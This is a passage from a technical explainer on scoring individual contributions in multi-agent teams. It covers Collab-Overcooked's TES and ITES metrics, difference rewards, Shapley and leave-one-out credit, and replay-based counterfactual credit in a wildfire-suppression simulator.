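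TES is 3/5, or 0.6, because Alice never picked up the chopped tofu and later items can't count until she does. This rule accounts for the whole difference between TES and ROUGE-L, which also respects order and falls when a history contains extra actions.

Sun and colleagues' verbal description of $D$ could mislead anyone who reimplements TES. They describe it as the longest order-preserving match, which sounds like the common subsequence in ROUGE-L, but their formula requires an unbroken run from the first item of the list. Only that reading gives the 0.6 in their example.

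### What the sign and the size mean

Sun and colleagues interpret a positive ITES as progress, and a zero or negative one as a sign that the action was redundant, premature or a wrong response. With a single reference, the rearranged formula shows how far that interpretation holds. If the next action matches, the change in TES is

$$\frac{D+1}{L+w} - \frac{D}{L} = \frac{L - wD}{L(L+w)}$$

The cook can't have matched more actions than it has taken, so $wD$ is at most $wn$, which is less than $L$. A matching action therefore always scores above zero, however much time the cook has wasted before it.

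If the action doesn't match, the change is

$$\frac{D}{L+w} - \frac{D}{L} = -\frac{wD}{L(L+w)}$$

This is negative once the cook has matched anything, and exactly zero before then. Useless actions at the start therefore go unpenalized at the time, but they lower the score of the first useful action. If Alice does five useless things before picking up the tofu, picking it up scores 0.183 rather than 0.322. Read individually, the scores make the five useless actions look harmless and the useful one look rather weak.

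The sizes are hard to interpret even in a perfect run. Bob's reference for the pumpkin soup has nine actions, and the dish fails if he omits any of them. If he performs them without a mistake, his scores are:

| Bob's action | ITES |
|---|---|
| pick up the slices from the counter | 0.192 |
| put them in the oven | 0.160 |
| bake | 0.135 |
| pick up the baked slices | 0.116 |
| put them in the pot | 0.100 |
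| cook | 0.088 |
| pick up the dish | 0.078 |
| fill it with soup | 0.069 |
| deliver | 0.062 |

Picking up the slices scores three times as much as delivering the soup because $L$ grows with every action, so each new match is divided by a larger number. The penalty for a wasted action instead grows, from 0.016 after Bob's first match to 0.049 after his eighth. A developer who used these sizes as training rewards would reward Bob more for starting the recipe than for finishing it. The sign is safer to use because it doesn't depend on where in the recipe an action falls, except that wasted actions at the very beginning carry no penalty.

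ITES does well on the test suggested earlier, which compares a clearly useful action with one that clearly isn't. After Alice has put the slices on the counter, fetching the clean dish scores +0.093, while fetching a spare pumpkin at the same moment scores −0.060. A milestone count would give both 0. The result for idling is less clear because it depends on whether the log includes waits. The kitchen's wait command takes the number of timesteps as an argument, so if waits are logged, a pause of five timesteps is penalized no more than a pause of one. If the log omits them, idling isn't penalized at all.

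The sign becomes less reliable when several actions are scored together. Suppose the new part of the history contains $k$ actions, of which $q$ match. TES rises if

$$\frac{D+q}{L+wk} > \frac{D}{L}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \frac{q}{k} > w\,\frac{D}{L} \approx 0.474 \times \mathrm{TES}$$

The matching share only has to exceed about 0.474 times the current TES. Because TES never exceeds 1, a bundle in which half the actions are useless always passes. The threshold is lower early in a task, and before the first match, a bundle with one useful action passes no matter how many useless ones it contains.

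For example, Alice's TES is 0.741 after she cuts the tofu. Someone then tells her to bring the chopped tofu to the counter, followed by an egg. Two of the four actions match the reference, which is well above the threshold of 0.351. Together, the four actions raise TES to 0.841 and score +0.100. Without the egg they would have scored +0.259, but a rule based only on the sign treats both cases the same. Scoring each action separately would show that fetching the egg lowers the score, and it would take almost no extra work because the log already lists the actions separately.

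### Asking for help and giving it

Bundles matter because Sun and colleagues use ITES mainly to score requests, which usually contain several actions. Bob has to write a request to Alice as a series of commands, such as picking up an apple from the ingredient dispenser and placing it on the counter, which makes the request comparable with a reference sequence. The evaluation adds the requested commands to Alice's history, as if she had carried them out, and checks whether her TES would rise.

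The *initiating capability* (IC) is the share of required collaborations in which it would:

$$\mathrm{IC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\mathrm{ITES}\big(a_{\mathrm{req}}^{(i)}, h\big) > 0\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of collaborations the task requires, $a_{\mathrm{req}}^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th request, and $h$ is the history of the cook who is supposed to act. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The *responding capability* (RC) uses the same formula but replaces the actions Bob asked for with the actions Alice chooses in reply.

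Unlike a score based on results, the initiating score penalizes both of Bob's earlier requests to cut a vegetable that was not on the chopping board, because cutting is not the next item on Alice's list. Alice passes when she adds the missing action after the first request and fails when she copies the second.

In another of the DeepSeek-V3 runs that Sun and colleagues describe, Bob asks Alice to pick up a cauliflower, put it on the board, cut it and place it on the counter. Alice tries to follow but gets the dispenser's name wrong, so her first command is invalid and the rest can't go ahead. Sun and colleagues count Bob's request as correct and Alice's response as a failure. But Bob's request also leaves out a step, because in the tofu and pumpkin references Alice has to pick the pieces up from the board before she can place them on the counter. If the cauliflower reference begins the same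 way, three of his four actions match and the request passes easily. The initiating score therefore shows that a request would move the work forward, but not that it is complete.

A failing score doesn't show what was wrong with a request either, so Sun and colleagues had to sort failed requests by hand into premature, repeated and irrelevant ones.

### Most models responded better than they asked

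Sun and colleagues tested 11 language models with 7 billion to more than 671 billion parameters. Each difficulty level has five dishes. The easiest dishes require at least two collaborative actions and the hardest require 17. Each model attempted each dish ten times, for a total of 300 runs per model and 3,300 overall.

Most models with at least 14 billion parameters scored higher on responding than on initiating. Larger models scored higher on the easiest dishes, but both scores fell at a similar rate for every model as the dishes got harder. Sun and colleagues conclude that asking for help is the main bottleneck, and attribute the better responses to the models' skill at following instructions.

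The finding is plausible, but the formulas suggest a different explanation. Both scores compare actions with the same history and the same references. If Alice carried out every request exactly as written, her responding score would equal Bob's initiating score. Her score can be higher only if she turns bad requests into good actions more often than she spoils good requests, so the gap measures how well the models repair requests.

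An analysis of the models' attention, the weight they give to different parts of their input, supports this view. In successful responses, the models gave more weight to the state of the kitchen and the rules of collaboration, while in failed responses they gave too much to the partner's instructions. In failed requests, the model in Bob's role instead focused on the recipe and neglected the rules of collaboration. Sun and colleagues then shifted the attention of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, towards the pattern of the successful cases and regenerated the answers. Performance improved by 35% to 64% on the previously failed cases and hardly changed on the previously successful ones.

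The two jobs also differ in difficulty. Bob has to break a recipe line such as "Cut a pumpkin into slices" into five commands and work out which of them he can't do himself, whereas Alice starts from his commands. The comparison shows which part of this kitchen's work goes wrong more often, but a model might do worse at asking because that job includes the planning.

These models are old by now; the most capable, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. Sun and colleagues' November 2025 version of the benchmark covers 13 models and still reports significant shortcomings in active collaboration. *Beyond Task Success*, a 2026 paper, tested teams from three model families in the same kitchen. Many teams had high success rates but also took redundant actions and left requests waiting or unanswered. Results depended strongly on which model played which cook. Prompting the models to reason about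 what their partner was thinking improved some measures but didn't reliably remove the failures. Either cook can be at fault for slow and unanswered requests, so these results don't settle whether asking is still the weaker skill.

The instructions also affect how well models collaborate. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper, varied the scaffold, which is the prompts and surrounding program through which a model plays the game. When the scaffold explained how to collaborate, larger models collaborated better, with copies of themselves and with other models. Without the explanation, the models struggled to find a good way to work together, and size no longer predicted performance. A low initiating score may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model, so a developer comparing two models should keep the scaffold fixed.

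### Routes that are not on the list

All these scores assume that the references cover every good way of doing the task. Sun and colleagues think it is possible to list every valid sequence for their dishes because the recipes are fixed. They acknowledge that in a more complex environment, a developer could list only some typical sequences, which would bias the scores.

Even the pumpkin soup shows how the bias would arise. Suppose Alice can carry only one thing at a time and needs free hands to cut. She can then do her seven actions in four orders, because she can get the dish before she fetches the pumpkin, just before the cut, just after it, or at the end. All four leave the slices and a dish on the counter. Sun and colleagues list only the last of these orders, which gets the slices to Bob soonest. By the same reasoning, Alice has twenty possible orders for a stew with sliced pumpkin and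 whole chickpeas.

Suppose Alice brings the dish first and the soup is still ready on time. Fetching and placing the dish both score 0, since neither is the first item on her list. The five pumpkin actions then match, but her TES stops at 5/7, or 0.714, because the next item is fetching a dish, and the dish is already on the counter. Fetching a second dish she doesn't need would raise her TES to 0.881, so the wasteful run would score higher than the efficient one.

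Developers can look for such gaps in their logs. If a run succeeded and a cook took no more actions than the reference contains, but the cook's TES is below 1, the cook probably found a route missing from the list. Adding that route as another reference fixes the score for later runs. Developers can also add slower routes, unless they want delays to count against the cook.

Having several references brings a difficulty of its own, because the best-matching one can change partway through. Suppose the stew has two references of nine actions each, one starting with the pumpkin and the other with the chickpeas. In one of the recorded runs, Alice planned to pick up the pumpkin, put it on the counter without cutting it, and pick up the chickpeas. If she did this and then placed the chickpeas on the counter too, her scores would be:

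| Alice's action | Best match | TES | ITES |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the pumpkin | pumpkin first | 0.192 | +0.192 |
| put it on the counter | pumpkin first | 0.176 | −0.016 |
| pick up the chickpeas | tie | 0.163 | −0.014 |
| put them on the counter | chickpeas first | 0.302 | +0.139 |

Picking up the chickpeas is as necessary as putting them down, but it scores below zero because the chickpea list has only tied with the pumpkin list at that point, while the history has grown longer. A matching action is therefore certain to score above zero only if it matches the reference that is already the best one. A match with another reference can score below zero if that reference is still behind or tied. Rescoring the finished run against the reference that fits it best at the end would remove this effect, but the scores would not be available while the cooks are working.

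TES also compares the wording of commands, not their results, which causes a problem at her next step. The next command on the chickpea list is to get a pumpkin from the ingredient dispenser. Picking up the pumpkin already on the counter would be more sensible, but that is a different command, so it doesn't match. TES can also give too much credit. If Alice picked up the chopped tofu, put it in the blender, and then placed an egg on the counter, she would complete her tofu list with a TES of 0.841, even though the tofu would not be on the counter.

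For the same reason, TES can't detect lost work. Suppose Bob follows his list up to picking up the clean dish, then delivers it empty, and it disappears. This lowers his score by 0.048, the same as any harmless extra action would. Alice then fetches another dish, which is the only way to save the soup, but she scores −0.063 for it because she has already finished her list. Where cooks often have to recover from mistakes, a measure based on the current state of the kitchen is a better choice, or at least a useful check on the negative scores.

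### Two cooks, two separate lists

TES matches each cook's history separately. If Alice finishes her list and Bob never touches the slices, she still scores 1. TES considers the number and order of her actions but not their timing, so slices that arrive too late for Bob to use score as high as slices that arrive early. When there are several references, the two cooks can be matched to different ones. Alice could get full marks for bringing the chickpeas first while Bob gets full marks for waiting for the pumpkin. Choosing the one reference with the highest average TES across the team would prevent this.

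Separate matching also leaves out how the cooks' actions depend on each other. *Who Is Helping Whom?* measures this dependence in Overcooked, the cooking game on which the benchmark builds. It describes actions in STRIPS, a notation that lists the facts an action needs and the facts it changes. One agent relies on another when one of its actions needs a fact that the other's action made true, as when Bob picks up slices that Alice put on the counter. The researchers paired leading trained agents with human participants and with models of human players. Earlier work had called these agents cooperative because their teams earned high rewards, but the team members relied on each other very little.

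In the standard Collab-Overcooked kitchen, the cooks must rely on each other and each has a fixed share of the work, so one list per cook is enough. *Beyond Task Success* adds kitchens in which either cook can finish the dish alone. Alice might then do all the work, half of it or none, and each division would need its own pair of lists.

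## Choosing what the action is compared with

An increment measures the change from the team's earlier state. To measure an action's marginal contribution instead, a developer must first decide what to replace the action with.

### Putting another action in its place

Let $G$ be the team's score, which can be a reward, a progress measure or the utility itself. Write $a_i$ for agent $i$'s action and $a_{-i}$ for everyone else's. The *difference reward* swaps $a_i$ for a fixed default action $c_i$ and leaves the other agents' actions alone:

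$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer call this score the *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him. The name fits best when the default is to do nothing. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* likens that version to the change in the team's score if the agent "had never existed".

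The choice of default can be awkward, as Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*. The *aristocrat utility* avoids it by averaging over everything the agent might have done, weighted by its own policy $\pi_i$:

$$AU_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b)\, G(b, a_{-i})$$

Suppose the soup is nearly ready, there is no dish on the counter, and $G$ is the probability of delivering on time. $G$ is 0.9 if Alice fetches a dish now, 0.5 if she waits, and 0.2 if she fills her hands with a spare pumpkin. Her policy chooses these actions with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so the average $G$ is 0.805.

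| Alice's action | Compared with waiting | Compared with the spare pumpkin | Compared with her own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetch a dish | +0.400 | +0.700 | +0.095 |
| wait | 0 | +0.300 | −0.305 |
| fetch a spare pumpkin | −0.300 | 0 | −0.605 |

The gaps between the actions are the same in every column. The choice of comparison only moves the zero point, but that matters to anyone who interprets whether a score is positive or negative. Even waiting looks like a contribution when compared with the pumpkin, while fetching the dish looks like a minor one when compared with her own policy, because she nearly always does it.

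The aristocrat utility is also circular. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, explain that when an agent starts to maximise it, the probabilities of the agent's actions change, so the average in the formula is no longer correct. Wolpert and Tumer work around this by using a fixed default close to the average action. For an agent with three equally likely moves, the default is a third of each. In their experience, this nearly always gave better team results than a default of doing nothing. It suits actions that are numbers, but not actions that can't be divided, such as Alice fetching a dish.

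COMA (Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients), a training method from 2018, applies the same averaging to future reward. It trains a critic, $Q(s,a)$, to predict the team's future reward from the state $s$ and everyone's actions $a$, and scores agent $i$ by

$$A^i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid s)\, Q(s, \langle b, a_{-i}\rangle)$$

The scores depend on the critic's accuracy. Castellini and colleagues wanted to avoid using a critic because its training targets change as its own estimates change. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, computes the aristocrat utility of the reward at each timestep and scores an action by summing these values from its timestep onward. It outperformed other methods in their tests, particularly in larger teams.

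It would not work in the kitchen, though. The only reward arrives when Bob delivers the soup, and nothing Alice does at that timestep affects it. Her differences therefore sum to 0 because each one is 0, whether or not she sliced the pumpkin. Castellini and colleagues offer a proof that their scores leave the average training update unchanged, but it treats later states as if they didn't depend on the agent's earlier actions, and Alice influences the reward only through later states. COMA can credit her because its critic estimates future rewards.

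### Two actions, scored three ways

*Leave-one-out* removes one contributor, which can be an action or a whole agent, and keeps all the others. Let $N$ be the full set of contributors and $v(S)$ the team's score when only those in $S$ are present. Then

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This is a difference reward with absence as the default. The *Shapley value* instead averages a contributor's marginal contribution over every order in which the $n$ contributors could be added:

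$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \big[v(B_R \cup \{i\}) - v(B_R)\big]$$

Here $R$ runs over all $n!$ orders, and $B_R$ is the set of contributors that come before $i$ in order $R$. These orders are used only for averaging, and every action that is present keeps its own place in the run.

Suppose a run has everything in place except two actions, and a finished soup is worth 1. In one case, the soup needs both actions, such as slicing the pumpkin and bringing a dish. In the other, either action is enough because both are trips to fetch a clean dish.

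| | Earlier action | Later action | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both needed** | | | |
| Increments in time order | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| **Either is enough** | | | |
| Increments in time order | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Increments depend on the order in which the cooks act. When the soup needs both actions, the cook who acts second gets all the credit, but when either action is enough, the cook who acts first gets it all. This is convenient for spotting redundant actions, because a trip for a dish scores 0 if one was already there.

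Leave-one-out ignores the order. It gives 1 to each of two essential actions because losing either would lose the soup, but the scores then add up to 2 for a single soup. With two trips for a dish, it gives both 0, because each is dispensable as long as the other stays. A developer who deleted every action with a score of 0 would therefore leave Bob with nothing to serve the soup in. The safe procedure is to delete one trip and score the run again, after which the remaining trip scores 1.

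The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full team's score and the score with nobody present, and contributors with interchangeable effects get equal shares. But here the values are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether one of the actions was unnecessary. In longer runs, they do. If we count the two actions that bring the dish in the sixteen-action soup as a single trip and add a second trip, each of the other fourteen actions gets 17/240, or about 0.071, while each trip gets 1/240, or about 0.004. A trip changes the score only in orders where all fourteen other actions come before it and the other trip comes after.

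This affects how far Shapley values discourage copying. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using these values to train teams of language models, and argue that an agent gets almost no credit for duplicating a teammate's work. This holds in the long soup run. But if a task needs only one action and a second agent repeats it, the copier gets ½ and the credit of the agent it copied drops from 1 to ½.

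The Shapley value also requires choosing a default. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) apply it to the individual actions of a single agent and replace the actions left out of each comparison with actions from a *baseline policy*. This can be random behaviour, a fixed reference policy or the agent's own policy, which they use in training. In one of their test problems, the agent's first action leads either to a branch where its last action decides the reward or to one where a coin flip does. Their method correctly gives the last action no credit on the coin-flip branch, even when the flip has a good outcome.

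The number of subsets to score doubles with each added contributor. Sixteen contributors form 65,536 subsets, whereas leave-one-out needs only 17 scores, one for the full run and one for each removal. For this reason, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses leave-one-out to train teams of language models.

### When a higher score means a better team

An agent trained on a private score will do whatever raises it. Wolpert and Tumer therefore want the private score $g_i$ to rise exactly when the agent's own change of action raises the team's score. For any two actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$, with everyone else's actions held fixed,

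$$g_i(a_i', a_{-i}) > g_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \iff G(a_i', a_{-i}) > G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

They call a system *factored* if this holds for every agent. The difference reward satisfies the condition because the term it subtracts, $G(c_i, a_{-i})$, doesn't contain the agent's actual action. When the agent switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, that term cancels:

$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

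The same argument applies to any subtracted term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. It covers leave-one-out, and also the aristocrat utility as long as the policy in the average stays fixed. It also covers the increment in a team's progress measure, because the state before the action is already fixed when the agent acts. But the increment is then aligned with the progress measure, which may not be aligned with the utility.

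A score based only on the agent's own history has no such guarantee, and TES violates the condition in both directions. Alice's score fell by 0.063 when she replaced the dish that Bob had lost, even though this saved the soup. A needless second dish would have raised her score by 0.167 when she had taken a route missing from the list.

Rewarding agents for being chosen causes a similar problem. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies teams in which several models answer a question and a router picks one answer to send out. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, and the router picks the first model's answer 80% of the time and the second model's otherwise. If both answers are right, removing the first model would not change the team's reward, but a rule that rewards only the chosen model gives it 0.8 on average.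 If only the second model is right, the first model's presence lowers the team's average reward by 0.8, but the rule gives it 0 instead of a penalty. The error always equals the reward that the model takes away from its competitor.

Shapley values can be misaligned too, because they include the agent's performance in teams smaller than the real one. Suppose Alice can work in a way that is worth 1 with Bob and 0 without him, or in a way that is worth 0.9 with him and 0.6 without him, while Bob alone achieves nothing. Her Shapley value is 0.5 for the first way and 0.75 for the second, so she would choose the second and lower the team's result by 0.1. For training, Ben-Gal and Tong prove that if absent agents are deleted, only the leave-one-out comparison with the full team is guaranteed to push an agent in the same direction, on average, as the team's reward. If absent agents act according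 to their usual policies, the comparisons for smaller teams also have this guarantee, and so does the Shapley value.

The simplest aligned score is the team's score itself, but it is noisy because everybody else's actions affect it too. Ben-Gal and Tong measured this noise with small Llama models solving school mathematics problems. In a team of three, one role's training updates were 0.41 times as noisy when based on a removal score as when based on the shared reward, and in a team of nine they were 0.09 times as noisy. The lower noise didn't improve training with three agents, but with nine, models trained on the removal score beat identical copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. The nine-agent test used a router that chose at random, so the models had little to coordinate.

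Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, found the same pattern in an older problem. Each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the team tried to make the devices' errors cancel out. With 100 agents, those that learned from the aristocrat utility did best, and those that learned from the team's score struggled.

Reducing noise can matter more than exact alignment. In Wolpert and Lawson's simulations with 50 agents, some scores that were not fully aligned but much less noisy consistently outperformed the aligned ones. A developer who has to simplify a difference reward to make it practical to compute may therefore lose less performance than the theory suggests.

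### Tasks that one agent can't move alone

Alignment doesn't help if no agent can change the team's score by itself. Zerbel and Tumer (2020), in *The Power of Suggestion*, give the example of a table that takes at least three agents to move. An agent that starts lifting alone is doing the right thing, but the table doesn't move, so its difference reward is 0. Agents learning by trial and error get no reward until at least three of them try lifting at the same time.

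Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, add imaginary partners. Their score asks how much the team would gain if $n$ copies of the agent were doing the same thing, and divides by the number of copies:

$$D^{++}_i(n) = \frac{G(a \text{ with } n \text{ extra copies of } i) - G(a)}{n}$$

The method adds copies one at a time until the score becomes positive. It also computes the ordinary difference reward and uses whichever is higher. If moving the table is worth 1, an agent that is lifting gets the following scores:

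| Agents lifting | Team's score | Difference reward | D++ | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 (two copies) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 (one copy) | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score rises as the real team gets closer to having enough lifters and falls to 0 when it has one more than it needs. In simulations where several robots exploring an area had to observe the same point at once, D++ outperformed both the team's score and the difference reward.

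Imaginary partners make an agent's reward less aligned with the team's progress. An agent that could do a useful chore worth 0.3 on its own would get more reward by standing at the table and lifting in vain. Zerbel and Tumer reduce this risk with a supervisor that suggests the imaginary partners. If a target needs only two more agents, the supervisor suggests helpful partners. If it needs five more, which are unlikely to turn up, the supervisor suggests partners that do nothing, so the agent gets no reward for waiting there.

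A copy also has the same abilities as the original, so a second Alice couldn't reach the oven either. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer found that robots of different types failed to coordinate when their hypothetical partners were only copies of themselves. Letting each robot learn which types of partner tended to produce a reward worked over 40% better than choosing the types at random.

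### Why no single number is enough

The disagreements in the two-action table are unavoidable. Ben-Gal and Tong ask when each agent can have one fixed number $\Delta_i$ such that the numbers add up to the right score for every possible group:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i = v(S) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N, \text{ with } v(\varnothing) = 0$$

The condition has to hold for groups of one, so $\Delta_i$ must be what agent $i$ achieves alone. The score of every larger group must then be the sum of what its members achieve alone, which is true only if the agents don't interact. For example, two essential actions achieve 0 each alone but 1 together, and two trips for the same dish achieve 1 each alone but only 1 together. No single number per action gives the right total for every group in either case.

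What does work is to let the contribution depend on who is already there:

$$\Delta_{i \mid S} = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that these are the only contributions that add up correctly in every order. An essential action contributes 0 alone and 1 with the other present, while a trip for a dish contributes 1 alone and 0 with the other present. Each method in the table uses these numbers. Leave-one-out uses the contribution when everyone else is present, the increment uses the contribution given what came earlier, and the Shapley value averages the contributions.

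With two contributors, a developer can report each one's marginal contribution with and without the other, which shows whether they complement or duplicate each other. With sixteen, each contributor has 32,768 such numbers. A practical compromise is to compute leave-one-out scores for all of them, then remove both members of any pair suspected of duplicating each other. If removing either one alone doesn't change the team's score but removing both lowers it by 1, they are substitutes.

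### Leave-one-out in teams of language models

*Agent That Matters* compared these methods on MetaGPT, a team of language-model agents with software-company roles such as Product Manager and QA Engineer (the tester). The team solved short programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP. The Product Manager was a *veto player*, a member without whom the rest achieve little or nothing. The QA Engineer contributed almost nothing or made the results slightly worse. In hierarchical teams like this one, leave-one-out was a reliable substitute for the Shapley value and for the Banzhaf value, which averages a member's marginal contribution over all subsets with equal weight.

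A veto player can get a high score even when its output is poor. If every other agent in a pipeline builds on the Product Manager's output, removing that role can stop the work regardless of the output's quality. The high score then shows that the team depends on the role, and a better Product Manager might not improve the results much.

*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested leave-one-out as a substitute for the Shapley value on four other benchmarks and four ways of connecting the agents. The average correlation between the two methods' rankings of the agents was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on how the study altered the agents, with 1 meaning the same order. Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens, and acting on its rankings gave nearly the same team performance as acting on the Shapley rankings.

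Part of the agreement comes from veto players, the essential agents that both methods rank at the top. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in every group and ranked only the others, the correlation fell by 0.113 on average. The correlation was lowest, at 0.10 to 0.50, on WorkBench, a set of office tasks. Two agents in that team had the same role, and adding the second brought no further gain. Leave-one-out gave most of the agents scores near 0, while the Shapley value credited them for what they could do in smaller teams. As in the example of the two clean dishes, a developer who suspects that agents overlap shouldn't rely on leave-one-out alone.

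Besides removing agents, Lu and colleagues measured the effect of giving them a different language model or better instructions. In teams with a central coordinator, removal concentrated the credit on a few indispensable roles, while the other two changes spread it more evenly. The scores were most useful when the comparison matched the change the developer planned to make. An earlier method used Shapley values based on removal to choose which agent should get better instructions, and improving that agent led to an average success rate of 44.2%. Choosing the agent by the effect of the new instructions raised this to 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with the Shapley value. The leave-one-out version used 79% fewer tokens than the Shapley version.

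## Computing the comparison by replay, removal or a learned critic

Comparing an action with the chosen baseline requires two scores, but the log contains only the score of the run that happened. To get the other score, a developer can restore the task and run it again with a different action, run it without one of the agents, or train a critic to predict the result.

### How a replay works

Suppose we want to know what Alice contributed by fetching the clean dish instead of waiting.

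1. Save the moment just before she acts. The copy has to include everything that affects what happens next: the kitchen, the clock, both cooks' histories, and the state of the random number generator.
2. Make a second version in which Alice waits. Leave Bob's action at that timestep as it was.
3. Give both versions the same random events.
4. Run both versions to a chosen stopping point, letting the cooks react to what they see.
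5. Subtract the score of the version in which she waits from the score of the version in which she fetches the dish. If chance plays a part, repeat with new random events and average the differences.

The third step matters because luck can affect the result far more than any one action. Say the oven breaks down in half of all runs and delays the soup by ten timesteps, while fetching the dish now saves one. If the two versions have separate breakdowns, the measured saving is −9, 1 or 11 timesteps, depending on which version had the faulty oven. If they share the breakdown, the saving is 1 every time. For two scores $G$ and $G'$,

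$$\mathrm{Var}(G - G') = \mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(G') - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G, G')$$

so the more the two scores rise and fall together, the less noisy their difference is. Statisticians call this technique *common random numbers*.

The computation required depends mostly on how far ahead the replay runs. Looking one timestep ahead takes one extra simulated timestep per agent. In a task of 100 timesteps, replaying one agent's action at every timestep and running each replay to the end takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 timesteps, about 50 times the length of the original run. That covers one alternative for each action and one set of random events.

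A short replay takes little compute and is precise, but it misses delayed effects. One timestep after Alice fetches the dish, the soup is no further along than if she had waited, so this replay has to run until delivery. A long replay includes delayed effects but also noise from every later decision. It can stop early if the two versions reach the same state and the cooks' decisions depend only on that state, not on what they remember.

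### Eight agents fighting a simulated fire

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tested both short and long replays with the FLARE simulator. In FLARE, a fire spreads randomly over a 64-by-64 grid for up to 100 timesteps while four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft try to contain it. At each timestep, every agent picks one of 20 actions, each combining a move with a way of fighting the fire. Ground crews can wet a cell or clear a strip down to bare soil, called a fireline, and aircraft can drop water on a patch. Agents can block each other's actions, because aircraft aren't allowed to drop water right next to a ground crew.

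For training, Moghaddasi used one-step replays. The simulator computes the next spread of the fire with and without one agent's treatment of the ground, using the same random draw $\xi$. The agent's credit is

$$d_i = r(x, P, \xi) - r(x, P^{-i}, \xi)$$

where $x$ is the current map, $P$ is the list of all the agents' treatments, $P^{-i}$ is that list without agent $i$'s, and $r$ is the team's reward, which is minus the burning added in that timestep. This is a difference reward with no treatment as the default. If two agents treat the same cells in the same way, both score 0, like the two trips for one dish. A move alone also scores 0, but the training algorithm adds up each agent's later rewards, so walking to the fire still earns credit if the agent then helps to put it out.

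In a test at 32 saved moments, the variance of this credit was 934 times larger when the two versions used separate random draws than when they shared them. Averaging over $M$ replays divides the variance by $M$, so separate draws would require 934 times as many replays for the same precision. With separate draws, 46.9% of the credits were negative, although no treatment can make the fire worse.

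Moghaddasi then trained teams on four kinds of feedback, with eight random seeds for each, and tested every team on the same 30 new fires. The burn score is the time each cell spent burning, up to a cap, averaged over the map. The table gives the average of the middle four seeds.

| Feedback | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
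| Replayed credit | 20.9% |
| Credit from a learned critic | 27.0% |

Replayed credit beat both the shared reward and the local reward with every seed. It led the shared reward by 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 7.7. The comparison with the local reward is more informative, because the local reward also gives each agent its own feedback. But the local reward also rewards agents for treatments that save nothing, and it rewards two agents for the same cell.

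Under the main rules, ground crews never ran out of water. When Moghaddasi made them refill and let firelines start from burned ground, replayed credit's lead grew. It scored 11.3%, compared with 17.5% for the local reward and 21.2% for the shared reward. Under an earlier version of the rules, a hand-written strategy that could see the whole fire beat the trained teams in two of five scenarios.

One-step credit also misses much of the value of a fireline, which comes from the spread it blocks later. This may help explain why, on the one fire Moghaddasi examined in detail, ground crews trained on replayed credit favoured wetting burning cells, which has an immediate benefit. Replays over several timesteps would credit firelines more fully, but nobody has yet trained teams on them in FLARE.

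The critic followed COMA's design. Four of its eight training runs ended with a policy that could no longer change, because all its action scores had passed a fixed limit. Removing the limit didn't help. The burn score was 27.3%, compared with 26.6% for the shared reward. Also training the critic on one-step replays of untaken actions lowered the burn score only to 26.9%.

### A good forecast can hide bad credit

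To find out what was wrong with the critics, Moghaddasi compared the credit they assigned with long replays. The test covered the four critics whose policies could still change. For each critic, it replayed each of the 20 actions of each of the eight agents 16 times from eight saved moments to the end of the fire, for a total of 20,480 continuations per critic.

The critics predicted the team's return well, with an R² of 0.91 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. But they overstated the credit due to individual actions by a factor of 9 to 16. With 64 replays per action at earlier moments in the fire, that factor rose to between 20 and 42, because averaging more replays removed noise that had inflated the estimate of true credit. Some noise remains, so even these factors are probably too low. For each critic, in 19 to 47 of the 64 cases, none of the 20 actions made any difference in any of the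 16 replays, yet the critic still rated some actions above others.

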